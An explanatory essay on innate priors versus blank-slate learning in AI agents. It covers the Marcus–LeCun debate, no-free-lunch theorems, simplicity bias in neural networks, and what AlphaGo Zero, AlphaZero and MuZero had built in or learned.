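# Innate priors and blank-slate learning in artificial agents: how a system could acquire its own rules and representations

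## What do "innate" and "blank slate" mean for a machine?

An artificial agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses actions and, in most modern designs, changes its behaviour based on the results. Its designers supply some of what it needs, such as a learning procedure, an input format and perhaps some facts about the task. It has to learn the rest from data or from its own trials. Researchers describe this division with two old terms from the philosophy of mind. A feature of a machine is *innate* if it was supplied by the designers rather than learned by the system from its own data or experience. A *blank slate* is a learner that starts with as little built-in knowledge, representation and machinery as possible.

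In AI, the terms became contentious over AlphaGo Zero, a program published in 2017 by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and DeepMind described it as "starting *tabula rasa*", Latin for a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) rejected this description in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, because DeepMind's programmers had written in the rules of Go, the layout of the board and a method for searching through moves. People quickly learn the rules of a game they have never seen, but the program, he wrote, "has no capacity for learning such rules or game representations". He took its success as evidence for built-in knowledge.

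In that paper, Marcus uses "AlphaStar" as a collective name for AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the version that also played chess and shogi. He is not referring to the program that plays the video game StarCraft II, which DeepMind gave the same name a year later. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that this program began its training by imitating human players.

### Marcus's formula

Marcus wrote the issue down as a function of four variables:

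cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate representational formats, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. The formula works as a checklist for asking where an ability came from, but it can't be used for calculation, because knowledge has no unit and Marcus does not specify *f*. A true blank slate would set *k* and *r* to zero and shrink *a* to almost nothing, leaving everything else to come from experience. Marcus's example of such a minimal *a* is an operation that adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in response to reward.

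The four variables overlap. Most people would call the rules of Go knowledge, but Marcus puts them under *r*, along with the structure of the board, and he splits the search method between *a* and *r*. The overlap doesn't undermine his argument, which requires only that the built-in variables be well above zero. Marcus also mentions a survey that found more than two dozen uses of the word "innate", and he defines it as "acquired independently of learning".

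### A game without instructions

A small example can illustrate most of the other vocabulary. A screen shows a four-by-four grid of blue and yellow tiles, and tiles change colour when the player clicks. The player gets no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 games of this general sort, in which the player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to find out both how the game works and how to win.

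The *rules* of a game cover which actions it allows, what each action changes and what counts as winning. The *transition function* gives the next state from the current state and the action, and the *goal condition* specifies which states count as success. Suppose that clicking a tile flips it and the tiles directly above, below and beside it, and that the player wins the level when all sixteen tiles are yellow. A player can master one part of the rules without the other, for example by learning to predict the effect of every click without knowing that the goal is to turn all the tiles yellow.

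Sixteen tiles in two colours have 65,536 possible arrangements, and each arrangement allows sixteen clicks, so a complete table of this transition function would have more than a million entries, although one English sentence can describe the same function. To make progress, a learner must find something like that sentence from a handful of clicks. This is *rule induction*, inferring general rules from particular observations. Suppose the learner clicks near the middle and five tiles flip in a plus shape. Every click might flip a plus, those same five tiles might flip wherever it clicks, or the plus might appear only on odd-numbered turns. The observation fits all of these rules equally well. Whatever makes a learner prefer one of them is its *inductive bias*, and the part of that bias it had before it encountered the tiles is its *prior*, wherever it came from.

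A programmer can also supply the learner's *representation*, the set of variables in which it describes a situation. For example, the programmer could give an agent sixteen colour values in four rows of four. An agent that receives a raw picture must first discover that the coloured dots come in blocks and that the blocks are what changes. Supplying the four rows does that work for the agent, which is why Marcus complains about representations as well as rules.

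An agent may also build a *world model*, its own model of how the environment responds to actions, which it can use to predict and plan. This model can be wrong, unlike the transition function, which defines how the environment actually responds. A world model may be stored in the weights of a neural network or written as a few lines of code.

*Reinforcement learning* means learning to act from rewards, without being shown the correct actions. On the tile grid, the only reward might arrive when the level ends, so an agent could click for a very long time before it had anything to learn from. *Tree search* means exploring possible sequences of moves and their outcomes before choosing one. Looking three clicks ahead means considering 4,096 sequences, and the agent has to predict what the clicks in each would do. AlphaGo Zero had the true rules of Go to work this out. An agent facing unexplained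 tiles has only its world model, and if that model is wrong, the search produces plans that work in the model but may fail in the real game.

*Pretraining* is training a language model on a large general body of data before it starts on a particular task. A model trained on text about puzzles in which pressing one light flips its neighbours has a useful prior for the tiles, but that prior isn't innate in the sense used here because it came from data. The *harness* is the software around a language model that gives it memory, tools and access to an environment. The model only produces text, so other code has to turn "row 2, column 3" into a click and send back the new picture. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes a prize-winning harness called The Duck, which lets a model play on indefinitely by discarding its oldest messages and keeping the standing instructions and recent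 history.

People write harnesses, so a harness can reintroduce human knowledge of a game. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore excludes harnesses from its official scores and gives every model the same short prompt. Even that prompt gives the model more information than a blank slate would have, because it begins by stating that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

### Ten candidates, and the answer "none"

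Marcus's paper grew partly out of a public debate on 5 October 2017 with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) who worked at New York University and Facebook. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, billed it as a contest between general mechanisms for learning from the environment and innate machinery specific to particular domains. Marcus brought a list of ten things that he thought an AI system might need from the start:

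- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations, in which "x is above y" can hold of any x and y
- operations over variables
- the difference between a type and a token, such as tiles in general and this tile
- a capacity to represent sets, places, paths, trajectories, obstacles and individuals that persist over time
- affordances, meaning what an object allows one to do with it
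- contiguity in space and time
- causality
- translational invariance, by which a pattern counts as the same pattern wherever it appears
- a capacity to weigh costs against benefits

He drew the list from his earlier book on the computations a mind requires and from Elizabeth Spelke's research on what infants understand. He later thought he should have included time. Several items would help with the tiles, although none is specific to tiles or to Go. For example, a learner with translational invariance would expect the plus shape to appear around the next tile it clicked, and could check this in a move or two.

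The moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on how many of the ten had to be innate. None, LeCun answered.

LeCun's other statements are milder than this one, which sounds like the blank slate in its purest form. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, notes that in remarks after the debate LeCun accepted at least local connectivity, a fixed structure that wires each unit of a network only to a small neighbourhood of others. Four months later he discussed the subject again at Stanford with Christopher Manning, a language-processing researcher. Abigail See (2018), who moderated, reported that Manning called built-in structure a "necessary good" and LeCun called it a "necessary evil". LeCun argued that any structure a designer imposes rests on assumptions that are false for some of the data, and claimed that a network without it would do just as well after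 longer training.

Marcus found it ironic that LeCun's most famous work, the convolutional network, has translational invariance built in, meaning that it detects the same small patterns at every position in an image. By 2022 LeCun was proposing a machine with some innate machinery. It would learn its world model largely by observation, but Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) also describes an "intrinsic cost", the counterpart of basic drives, which is "hard-wired and immutable". An agent that plans to keep a fixed cost low is fairly close to the last item on Marcus's list.

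### Locke and Chomsky

The debate over innateness is much older than computers. John Locke began his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) with a long attack on innate ideas and principles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* dates the modern debate to that attack. Locke's view, that the mind starts as white paper and experience writes on it, is called *empiricism*. The opposing view, *nativism*, holds that important parts of our understanding are present from the start. Few scientists accepted it until the linguist Noam Chomsky revived it in the 1950s and 1960s. The encyclopedia's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012) summarizes his argument that children probably start with some information specific to language, because they master a very complex grammar without much systematic training.

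LeCun is closer to Locke and Marcus is closer to Chomsky, but both traditions accept innate mechanisms for learning. Locke compared the mind at birth to blank paper because he thought it had no ideas, but he also thought people were born with memory and the ability to combine ideas once they had some. As Marcus stresses, Chomsky's "language acquisition device" is a device for learning.

For this reason Buckner, a philosopher sympathetic to empiricism, regards Marcus's formula as a caricature. The formula limits the empiricist to a rule for adjusting weights, a restriction that hardly any empiricist ever accepted. Even the behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour without mentioning inner mental states, assumed reflexes, needs and senses from the start. Buckner seems right about the history, but his objection does less to weaken Marcus's case against DeepMind, because DeepMind chose the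 words *tabula rasa*, and the rules of Go are not a general faculty like memory.

### Three separate questions

Much of the argument makes no progress because people treat three questions as one: whether a learner needs anything built in, whether the built-in part has to be specific to one domain, and whether a programmer has to supply it.

Hardly anyone disputes that a learner needs something innate. Marcus (2022) argues in *5 myths about learning and innateness* that a learner may acquire some of its learning methods, but it must use a method to acquire them, so at least one must be innate to avoid an infinite regress. He concludes that everyone is already a nativist, like it or not. By that standard LeCun is a nativist too, so the term no longer distinguishes his position from Marcus's.

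The current disagreement is over how much innate structure is specialised for particular domains. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, define an "acquisition base" as all the unlearned psychological structures on which a learner's later concepts rest. Empiricists fill the base mostly with sensory and motor representations and general-purpose learning mechanisms. Rationalists accept these and add abstract representations and mechanisms specialised for particular subjects. Buckner illustrates the range from specialised to general with an innate detector that responds only to flies and a memory store that can hold anything. Most of the disputed cases lie in between. Marcus cites AlphaGo Zero's tree search as evidence against the blank slate. Buckner replies that an empiricist can accept tree search if the same mechanism works in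 many other domains, and finds it more suspicious that DeepMind tuned parts of the network to Go.

The success of deep learning does not settle how specialised a mind's starting equipment must be. *The New Associationism* (2026) argues that this success gives empiricism only limited direct support, but undermines an old argument that nativism must be true because nobody could give a workable account of learning.

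Where the prior comes from is a separate question. In animals it comes from evolution, which Marcus describes as a way of building machinery with prior knowledge in it. He rejects the reply, which some people make to nativists, that evolution is itself a slow kind of learning, because a definition that loose would also make rock formations products of learning. In machines, the prior has more possible sources. A programmer can write down that a click affects neighbouring tiles, but a network can also acquire that expectation from pretraining or from a few thousand earlier tile games. Three agents might therefore have the same rather specialised prior and play identically, even though only one of them got it from a programmer.

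Marcus's complaint about the Go programs is that programmers supplied the rules and representations, which does not show that they had to. He likewise distinguished between what he had shown and what he was suggesting. It seemed indisputable to him that DeepMind had removed less human knowledge than it claimed, but he called his broader suggestion, that the right innate knowledge would help machines across many kinds of problem, weaker because, as far as he knew, nobody had searched systematically for what that knowledge might be.

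## Can anything learn without built-in assumptions?

A learner needs built-in assumptions, known as inductive bias, to generalise. Without them, it can remember the cases it has seen, but it has no grounds for expecting one outcome rather than another in a new case. The classic argument comes from *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980), a paper about programs that learn a concept from examples and counterexamples. A program with no bias can judge a generalisation only by whether it agrees with the examples. It considers every possible way of dividing the cases into members and non-members of the concept, and discards only the divisions that contradict an example. For each remaining division that includes a given new case, there is another that differs only in excluding it. The remaining divisions therefore split evenly on every unseen case, so the program can classify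 only the examples it was given.

### Eight bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a version small enough to check by hand. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no features: whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it reeks. These features allow eight kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

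Suppose the person has tried six of the eight kinds and disliked them all. Only two labels are still open, which leaves four rules:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six kinds already tried | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty |
| Seventh kind | not tasty | not tasty | tasty | tasty |
| Eighth kind | not tasty | tasty | not tasty | tasty |

Most people would expect the last two bowls to be bad as well. That guess is entirely right under Rule 1, half right under Rules 2 and 3, and entirely wrong under Rule 4. Guessing that both bowls are delicious gives the same results with Rules 1 and 4 swapped. Every other pair of guesses is also entirely right under one rule, half right under two and entirely wrong under one, so the average error across the four rules is one half whatever the learner guesses. Trying the seventh bowl wouldn't help with the eighth,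 because the eighth would be bad under one of the two remaining rules and delicious under the other.

The pessimistic guess seems better because we assume that taste depends on heat, colour and smell in a fairly regular way. That assumption may well be true, but we did not learn it from the six bowls.

### Wolpert's theorem

The mathematician David Wolpert turned this kind of counting into a general result, now known as a *no-free-lunch theorem*. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that for any two learning algorithms A and B, there are "as many" possible targets on which A has the lower expected error as there are on which B does. A target is the true relation between inputs and labels. The result depends on how one measures error and how one takes the average:

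- Only cases outside the training data count towards the error. Most learning theory also counts cases that the learner has already seen, which gives an advantage to anything with a memory.
- The error is the misclassification rate, so every wrong label costs the same. The theorem can fail for other ways of scoring.
- Every possible target has equal weight in the average.

With two labels, every algorithm then has an expected error of one half, as in the oatmeal example. The simplest version also assumes no noise, so identical inputs always have the same label, but the theorem extends to noisy labels.

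Practitioners commonly use *cross-validation* to choose between learning methods. They hold back part of the data, train each method on the rest and keep whichever makes the fewest errors on the part held back. Wolpert also considered anti-cross-validation, which keeps the method that makes the most errors. Absurd as it looks, the two procedures do equally well under his conditions.

Marcus cites this theorem to show that *a*, the innate algorithms in his formula, cannot be zero. He also cites an older result by Stuart Geman and colleagues to show the same for *r*, the representational formats.

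### Why the theorem settles so little

Marcus is right, but the conclusion is weak because any program that makes definite predictions has an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the theorem covers every possible mapping from data to predictions, including one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far and one that ignores the data. Both have an inductive bias, although a useless one. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the bias has to be specific to a domain or whether a programmer has to write it.

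The more dramatic claim that no learning algorithm is better than any other depends on giving every target equal weight, which is a much stronger assumption than it looks. Giving all 256 oatmeal rules the same probability is equivalent to labeling each kind of bowl with a separate fair coin toss. The labels of six bowls then carry no information about the other two, so every learner does only as well as guessing on those two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote earlier critics who called this a "uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

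They keep a weaker claim that doesn't need the equal weights. Any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well, so no such learner is universal. They also argue that many standard methods were never meant to work from data alone. These methods take both the data and a set of candidate rules that the user thinks suit the problem, and it is fair to ask how well a method does relative to those candidates.

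In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says he used the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions, not as a description of the real world. His formula multiplies an algorithm's performance on each target by the probability of that target and adds up the results, so an algorithm does well if it suits the targets that actually occur. Showing that the real distribution is not uniform therefore isn't enough to justify an algorithm, because the distribution might be skewed against it. Wolpert adds that algorithms tie again when they are compared across all possible distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this repeats the disputed step, because it treats all distributions equally, just as the uniform distribution treats all targets equally.

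I think the critics are right about the equal weights, but Wolpert's point about alignment still holds. Anyone who claims that a learner will generalise has to say something about the problems it will meet.

### What a smaller set of rules buys

A learner's *hypothesis space* is the set of all rules it can consider. The most direct way to build in a bias is to make this space smaller, and a standard result in learning theory shows how much this reduces the number of training examples the learner needs.

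Take a rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that it agrees with one randomly drawn example is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it agrees with *m* independent examples is less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*m*). If the hypothesis space *H* contains |*H*| rules, the chance that any bad rule survives all *m* examples is at most |*H*| *e*^(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be no greater than a small number δ, and solving for *m*, gives

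*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, a learner can pick any rule in the space that fits them all, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error will be no greater than ε. The guarantee assumes that the space contains a correct rule and that the examples come independently from the same source as the later cases.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner has a 95% chance of being right at least 90% of the time. About a billion rules can be written in 30 bits, roughly four characters of plain text. Choosing among them with that guarantee takes about 240 examples. This number grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling the rules adds only about seven examples.

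If every function of 20 binary inputs is allowed, there are 1,048,576 possible input combinations and 2^1,048,576 functions. The formula then gives about 7.3 million examples as sufficient, seven times the number of combinations, though fewer can be enough. If all combinations are equally likely, a learner that only memorises would see nine-tenths of them after about 2.4 million random draws. But it would have learned by seeing nearly every combination, which is the only way Mitchell's unbiased program could learn.

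Built-in assumptions can also prevent learning. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) warned that a program with a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to describe the one it needs, however much data it gets. They proposed a program that could extend its own language, using several sources of knowledge to suggest additions.

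### Preferring short descriptions

A learner can get much of the same benefit by ranking rules instead of excluding them. Suppose that it gives each hypothesis *h* a weight *P*(*h*) before seeing any data, with all the weights adding up to no more than one. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a guarantee for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ error on the *n* examples + √((ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

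A natural choice is to halve the weight for every extra bit in the description, so that a rule of *K* bits has weight 2^(−*K*). The weights then sum to at most 1, provided no description is also the beginning of another. With 10,000 examples and δ at 0.05, the margin on the right is about 3.4 percentage points for a 30-bit rule and about 32 points for a 3,000-bit rule. A learner can still choose the longer rule, but should have far more data before trusting it.

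The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Very few strings are simple in this sense, because there are so few short programs. Among all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. For a function with 20 binary inputs and one binary output, the table of all answers is a string of 1,048,576 bits, so nearly all such functions have no description appreciably shorter than their table.

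In 1964 Ray Solomonoff applied the idea to every possible program. His method, *Solomonoff induction*, discards the programs that contradict the data, weights the rest by 2^(−length) and predicts by weighted vote. If a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program both fit, the shorter one has 1,024 times the weight. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes this as combining Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation, with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits. No computer can carry out the procedure exactly, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program, so it serves as an ideal to compare real learners against.

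Even this ideal learner has a built-in assumption, because the length of a description depends on the language. In the earlier four-by-four grid of tiles, numbered from 1 to 16, a click on tile 6 flipped a plus shape. The rule "flip the clicked tile and its neighbours" is short in a language with a word for "neighbour". In a language that has only tile numbers, that correct rule takes a table with sixteen entries, and the short rule is "flip 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10 wherever the click lands". Two learners that follow Occam's razor, each using one of these languages, would therefore expect different results from the second click.

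A partial answer from mathematics is that switching languages changes any description length by no more than a fixed amount, because one can always add a translator from one language to another. That amount stops mattering with enough data, but a player who has made three clicks doesn't have enough. Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect the theorems to a related riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who observed in 1954 that the past always contains several patterns, which continue in different ways. Even someone who knew that patterns continue would have to decide which patterns to count.

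### Is this preference already in neural networks?

Neural networks can represent a huge range of functions, including ones that fit the training data perfectly but fail on new data. They should generalise badly according to the counting argument, and for years many researchers were puzzled that they don't. One explanation is that the networks have a built-in bias towards simple functions.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this on functions of seven binary inputs. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. They first set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed before any training. Individual simple functions turned up far more often than individual complex ones. A function's probability roughly halved with each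 extra bit of complexity, which almost exactly cancelled the doubling in the number of functions.

As complexity *K* increases, the fall in each function's probability has to closely cancel the growth in the number of functions. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9*K*), functions with 100 bits of complexity would together be about a thousand times as likely as the simplest, and a network would usually learn a needlessly complicated function.

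To show that the bias was responsible for good generalisation, the researchers varied its strength. They used a type of artificial neuron for which more widely spread initial random weights weaken the preference for simplicity. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until both got every training answer right, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the weakly biased network made many more errors than the strongly biased one, even though it still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. Both networks did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

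The researchers also limited the learners to hypotheses up to a maximum complexity. All the learners did best when this limit matched the target's complexity. As the researchers raised the limit, the random learner's error grew steadily, while the strongly biased network's error hardly changed, so someone using that network does not need to know the target's complexity in advance. Weakening the bias also made networks generalise worse in larger tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, although the researchers could not calculate all the probabilities directly in those tests.

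Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for the same bias in networks that people use in practice. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel for each column of the table, and trained an image-recognition network on these pictures. The network was designed on the assumption that nearby pixels are related, which was meaningless for this data. It still learned to predict the labels reasonably well, and a bound based on the compressed size of the trained network accounted for most of its performance.

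Their language-model experiments used number sequences from short formulas. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions assigned simple sequences more probability than the small ones did. This preference could have come from the large amount of text GPT-3 was trained on. But when the researchers sampled from an earlier model, GPT-2, with random weights and no training, it also produced simple, repetitive sequences much more often than chance would, and training strengthened this tendency.

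The untrained networks matter most for the question of innateness because their bias can't have come from data. It must come from the architecture and the way designers set the starting weights, so it is innate in the sense used here, even though nobody wrote down "prefer simple functions". The training procedure may contribute less than people often suppose. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until a network happened to fit its training data, and the resulting networks generalised competitively with ordinarily trained ones.

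Wilson draws a practical lesson from this work, which is to replace hard restrictions with *soft* inductive biases. His simplest example is fitting a curve through points. A polynomial of degree 2 can only make a parabola, while one of degree 15 can wiggle through almost anything. Wilson uses degree 15 but adds a penalty that grows with each higher power:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γ^*j* *w*ⱼ², with γ > 1

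where *w*ⱼ is the coefficient of the *j*th power. If the points lie on a line, the cheapest solution is the line. If they need more bends, the curve can pay for them. Across three problems of different complexity and a range of sample sizes, this curve did as well as or better than both a plain degree-2 and a plain degree-15 polynomial. Designers can soften built-in symmetries in the same way.

### Have they answered Wolpert?

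These researchers do not refute Wolpert. Mingard and colleagues accept that, averaged over all targets, their strongly biased, weakly biased and random learners would do equally badly. Goldblum and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own, showing that no classifier of limited size can do noticeably better than chance if the labels are random and there are enough of them. They reject the uniform average over targets. Wolpert (2020) had already criticized earlier researchers who replied with arguments based on description length. In his view, they simply assumed a particular prior and then found that some algorithms suit it.

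He is right about the logic, but Goldblum and colleagues have evidence for their assumption. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and most shrank far below the size that random labels would need. Real data could have failed this test. The evidence is limited because people tend to collect datasets where they expect to find a pattern, so the datasets are not a random sample of all problems. Using past datasets to predict what the next one will be like is also induction, which David Hume argued in the eighteenth century cannot be justified without circularity. No experiment can remove that difficulty, but it applies equally to every reason for expecting a method to work, so it gives a designer no reason to prefer a specialised learner to a general one.

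Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone chose the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-back examples, the winner's score on new data would differ from its score on those examples by less than 3.4 percentage points, with 99% confidence. This guarantees only that the two scores will be close, so it does not vindicate cross-validation against Wolpert, though it may seem to. If the labels were coin tosses, the winner would score about 50% on both the held-back examples and the new data.

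One broad bias can support learning in many domains, which is the important result for the dispute between Marcus and LeCun. Wilson observes that machine learning has moved from hand-made features to different networks for images and text, and then to a single design, the transformer, for nearly everything. This is the opposite of what many people took Wolpert's no free lunch theorem to mean, that every domain needs its own specially designed learner. A preference for simplicity is built in, but it isn't specific to any domain. So a nativist who wants objects, places or causes built in as well needs some argument other than Wolpert's theorem.

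A preference for simplicity can mislead a learner. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) warns that a simple solution to a hard problem often relies on a superficial feature that happens to work in the training data. For example, a player who has clicked only the four middle tiles of the grid has seen five tiles flip every time. The rule "every click flips five tiles" is short and fits everything the player has seen, but a click in the corner flips three. Mingard and colleagues say they are explaining why large networks generalise at all, not why one good network beats another. They expect biases other than simplicity to be important in models such as GPT-4.

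The language in which a learner describes rules also affects how fast it learns. At the accuracy used earlier, each extra bit in the description of a rule adds about seven examples to the number that guarantees success. If the right rule takes 30 bits in a language suited to the problem and 300 bits in a general-purpose one, both learners eventually succeed, but the guarantee requires about 240 examples in the first case and 2,100 in the second.

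## What was built into AlphaGo Zero, and what did later game players learn for themselves?

AlphaGo Zero didn't have to find a good language for describing Go, because its programmers supplied one along with the rules. They also published a list of what they had supplied. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a *Nature* paper of October 2017, named the items that someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game:

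- the rules, which the program used to work out the position after each imagined move, to find the legal moves and to score finished games
- Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that gives a definite score even if play stops before the players have settled their borders
- the shape of the board, supplied as a 19 × 19 image to a neural network laid out to match
- the symmetries of Go, whose rules stay the same if someone rotates or reflects the board or (bonus points for White aside) swaps the colours

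The symmetries turned each position into eight training examples. The list contains no advice about good play. All earlier Go programs had a rule against filling in one's own eyes, the empty points that keep a group of stones alive, but AlphaGo Zero did not have even that rule.

The program's neural network took a position as input and produced a probability for each move and a *value*, an estimate of who would win. Its weights started out random. Before each move, the program used a method called Monte Carlo tree search to run 1,600 simulations through a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation followed promising moves to a new position, where the network estimated the value, and the program averaged that value into its record of every move on the path. The moves simulated most often were usually better than those the network had initially rated highest. The program therefore trained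 the network to match the search's move choices and to predict the winner, which improved later searches.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached a rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it chose its moves without search. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

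### One algorithm, three sets of rules

AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), applied nearly the same algorithm to Go, chess and shogi. It dropped the symmetries, which chess and shogi lack, and its search was not tuned separately for each game. AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. But it had played 21 million games of Go in training, more than four times as many as that version, so the result doesn't show that the symmetries were useless.

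In chess, the programmers had to supply more knowledge of the rules than in Go. The network received a position as 119 planes, board-sized grids that each record one kind of fact, such as where the player's knights stand. Fourteen planes described each of the last eight positions, and seven more recorded information such as castling rights and the number of moves without progress, since fifty make a draw. The network's output had 73 planes, with 56 for sliding up to seven squares in eight directions, eight for knight moves, and nine for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. Together they covered 4,672 possible moves, and the program set the probability of every illegal one to zero.

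The arrangement of these moves mattered little. When Silver and colleagues replaced the planes with a plain list of moves, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical. But the list still contained only moves that some chess piece can make, and the program still removed the illegal ones.

AlphaZero also showed that built-in structure doesn't have to fit a game closely. Convolution suits Go, where the rules are local and the same everywhere on the board. It suits chess less well, because a queen can cross the board in one move and pawns only move forward. Yet after 44 million games of training, AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program.

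### The Atari system of 2015

DeepMind listed the knowledge of Go that it built into the program, while Marcus counts everything the designers built in. Tree search is central to his objection but missing from DeepMind's list. The program was a *tabula rasa* only if general machinery like this doesn't count. Both counts are accurate, and DeepMind stated openly that the program had the rules.

Marcus pointed out that DeepMind had already made something closer to a blank slate. In 2015 it published a system, often called the deep Q-network, that learned to play Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. The system estimated how much future reward each joystick action would bring and mostly chose the action with the highest estimate. It used convolution but had no programmed rules, no board planes, no extra examples made from symmetries and no tree search.

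Marcus assumed that the Atari system could not have played Go at the highest level, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its additional innate structure. He also suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and not reported the failure, but he had no evidence for this. His inference about AlphaGo Zero looks sound. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that methods like the Atari system's, which learn what to do without learning a model of the environment, were far from the best at chess and Go.

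However, the Atari system learned only which actions raised its score. It did not learn rules that would let it predict the next screen, so it could not look ahead. To answer Marcus, a program would have to learn a model of the game that was good enough to plan with.

### How MuZero plans a move

MuZero, the system that Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced, keeps AlphaZero's tree search but replaces the programmed rules inside it with a learned model. It consists of three functions, all neural networks:

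- The *representation function*, *s*⁰ = *h*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ), turns recent observations, such as board positions or screens, into an array of numbers called a hidden state.
- The *dynamics function*, (*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ) = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ), takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function*, (*p*ᵏ, *v*ᵏ) = *f*(*s*ᵏ), produces move probabilities and a value from a hidden state.

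Suppose that MuZero has to move in a game of Go. It encodes the last eight positions with *h*, gets its first guesses from *f* and removes the illegal moves. It then runs 800 simulations. At each point in the tree, a simulation chooses the action *a* with the highest score:

score = *Q*(*a*) + *P*(*a*) × √(total visits) / (1 + *N*(*a*)) × *C*

*Q* is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the action, *P* is the probability from *f*, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried the action. *C* begins at about 1.25 and grows very slowly.

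For example, suppose 100 simulations have finished. Sixty went through move A, which has a probability of 0.4 and an average value of 0.55. Only four went through move B, which has a probability of 0.2 and an average value of 0.50. A scores about 0.63 and B about 1.00, so the next simulation tries B. Its average value is slightly lower, but it has been tried much less often.

The simulation applies *g* to get the hidden state that follows B, and continues down the tree in the same way until it reaches an action it hasn't tried. It computes one new hidden state there, evaluates it with *f* and updates the averages along the path. It never uses a board or the game's rules. When all the simulations have finished, MuZero picks a move with probability proportional to its visits, so a move with 480 of the 800 visits has a 60% chance. The real game applies its rules only after MuZero has picked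 the move.

Atari scores can run into the hundreds of thousands, while a board game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. MuZero rescales *Q* to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the search tree so far, so that it doesn't have to be given the range for each game.

### How it learns the model

MuZero trains on its own past games. It takes a position from a stored game and the five moves that followed, applies *h* once, and then applies *g* five times with those moves as input. The training procedure adjusts all three functions together to reduce

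loss = Σₖ (reward errorₖ + value errorₖ + policy errorₖ) + *c*‖θ‖²

where *k* runs from 0 to 5. The policy error compares *p*ᵏ with the proportions of visits that the search produced at that point in the real game. The value error compares *v*ᵏ with the game's final result or, in Atari, with the rewards of the next ten steps plus an estimate of the rest. The reward error compares *r*ᵏ with the reward received, and drops out in board games, where only the result counts. The last term discourages large weights.

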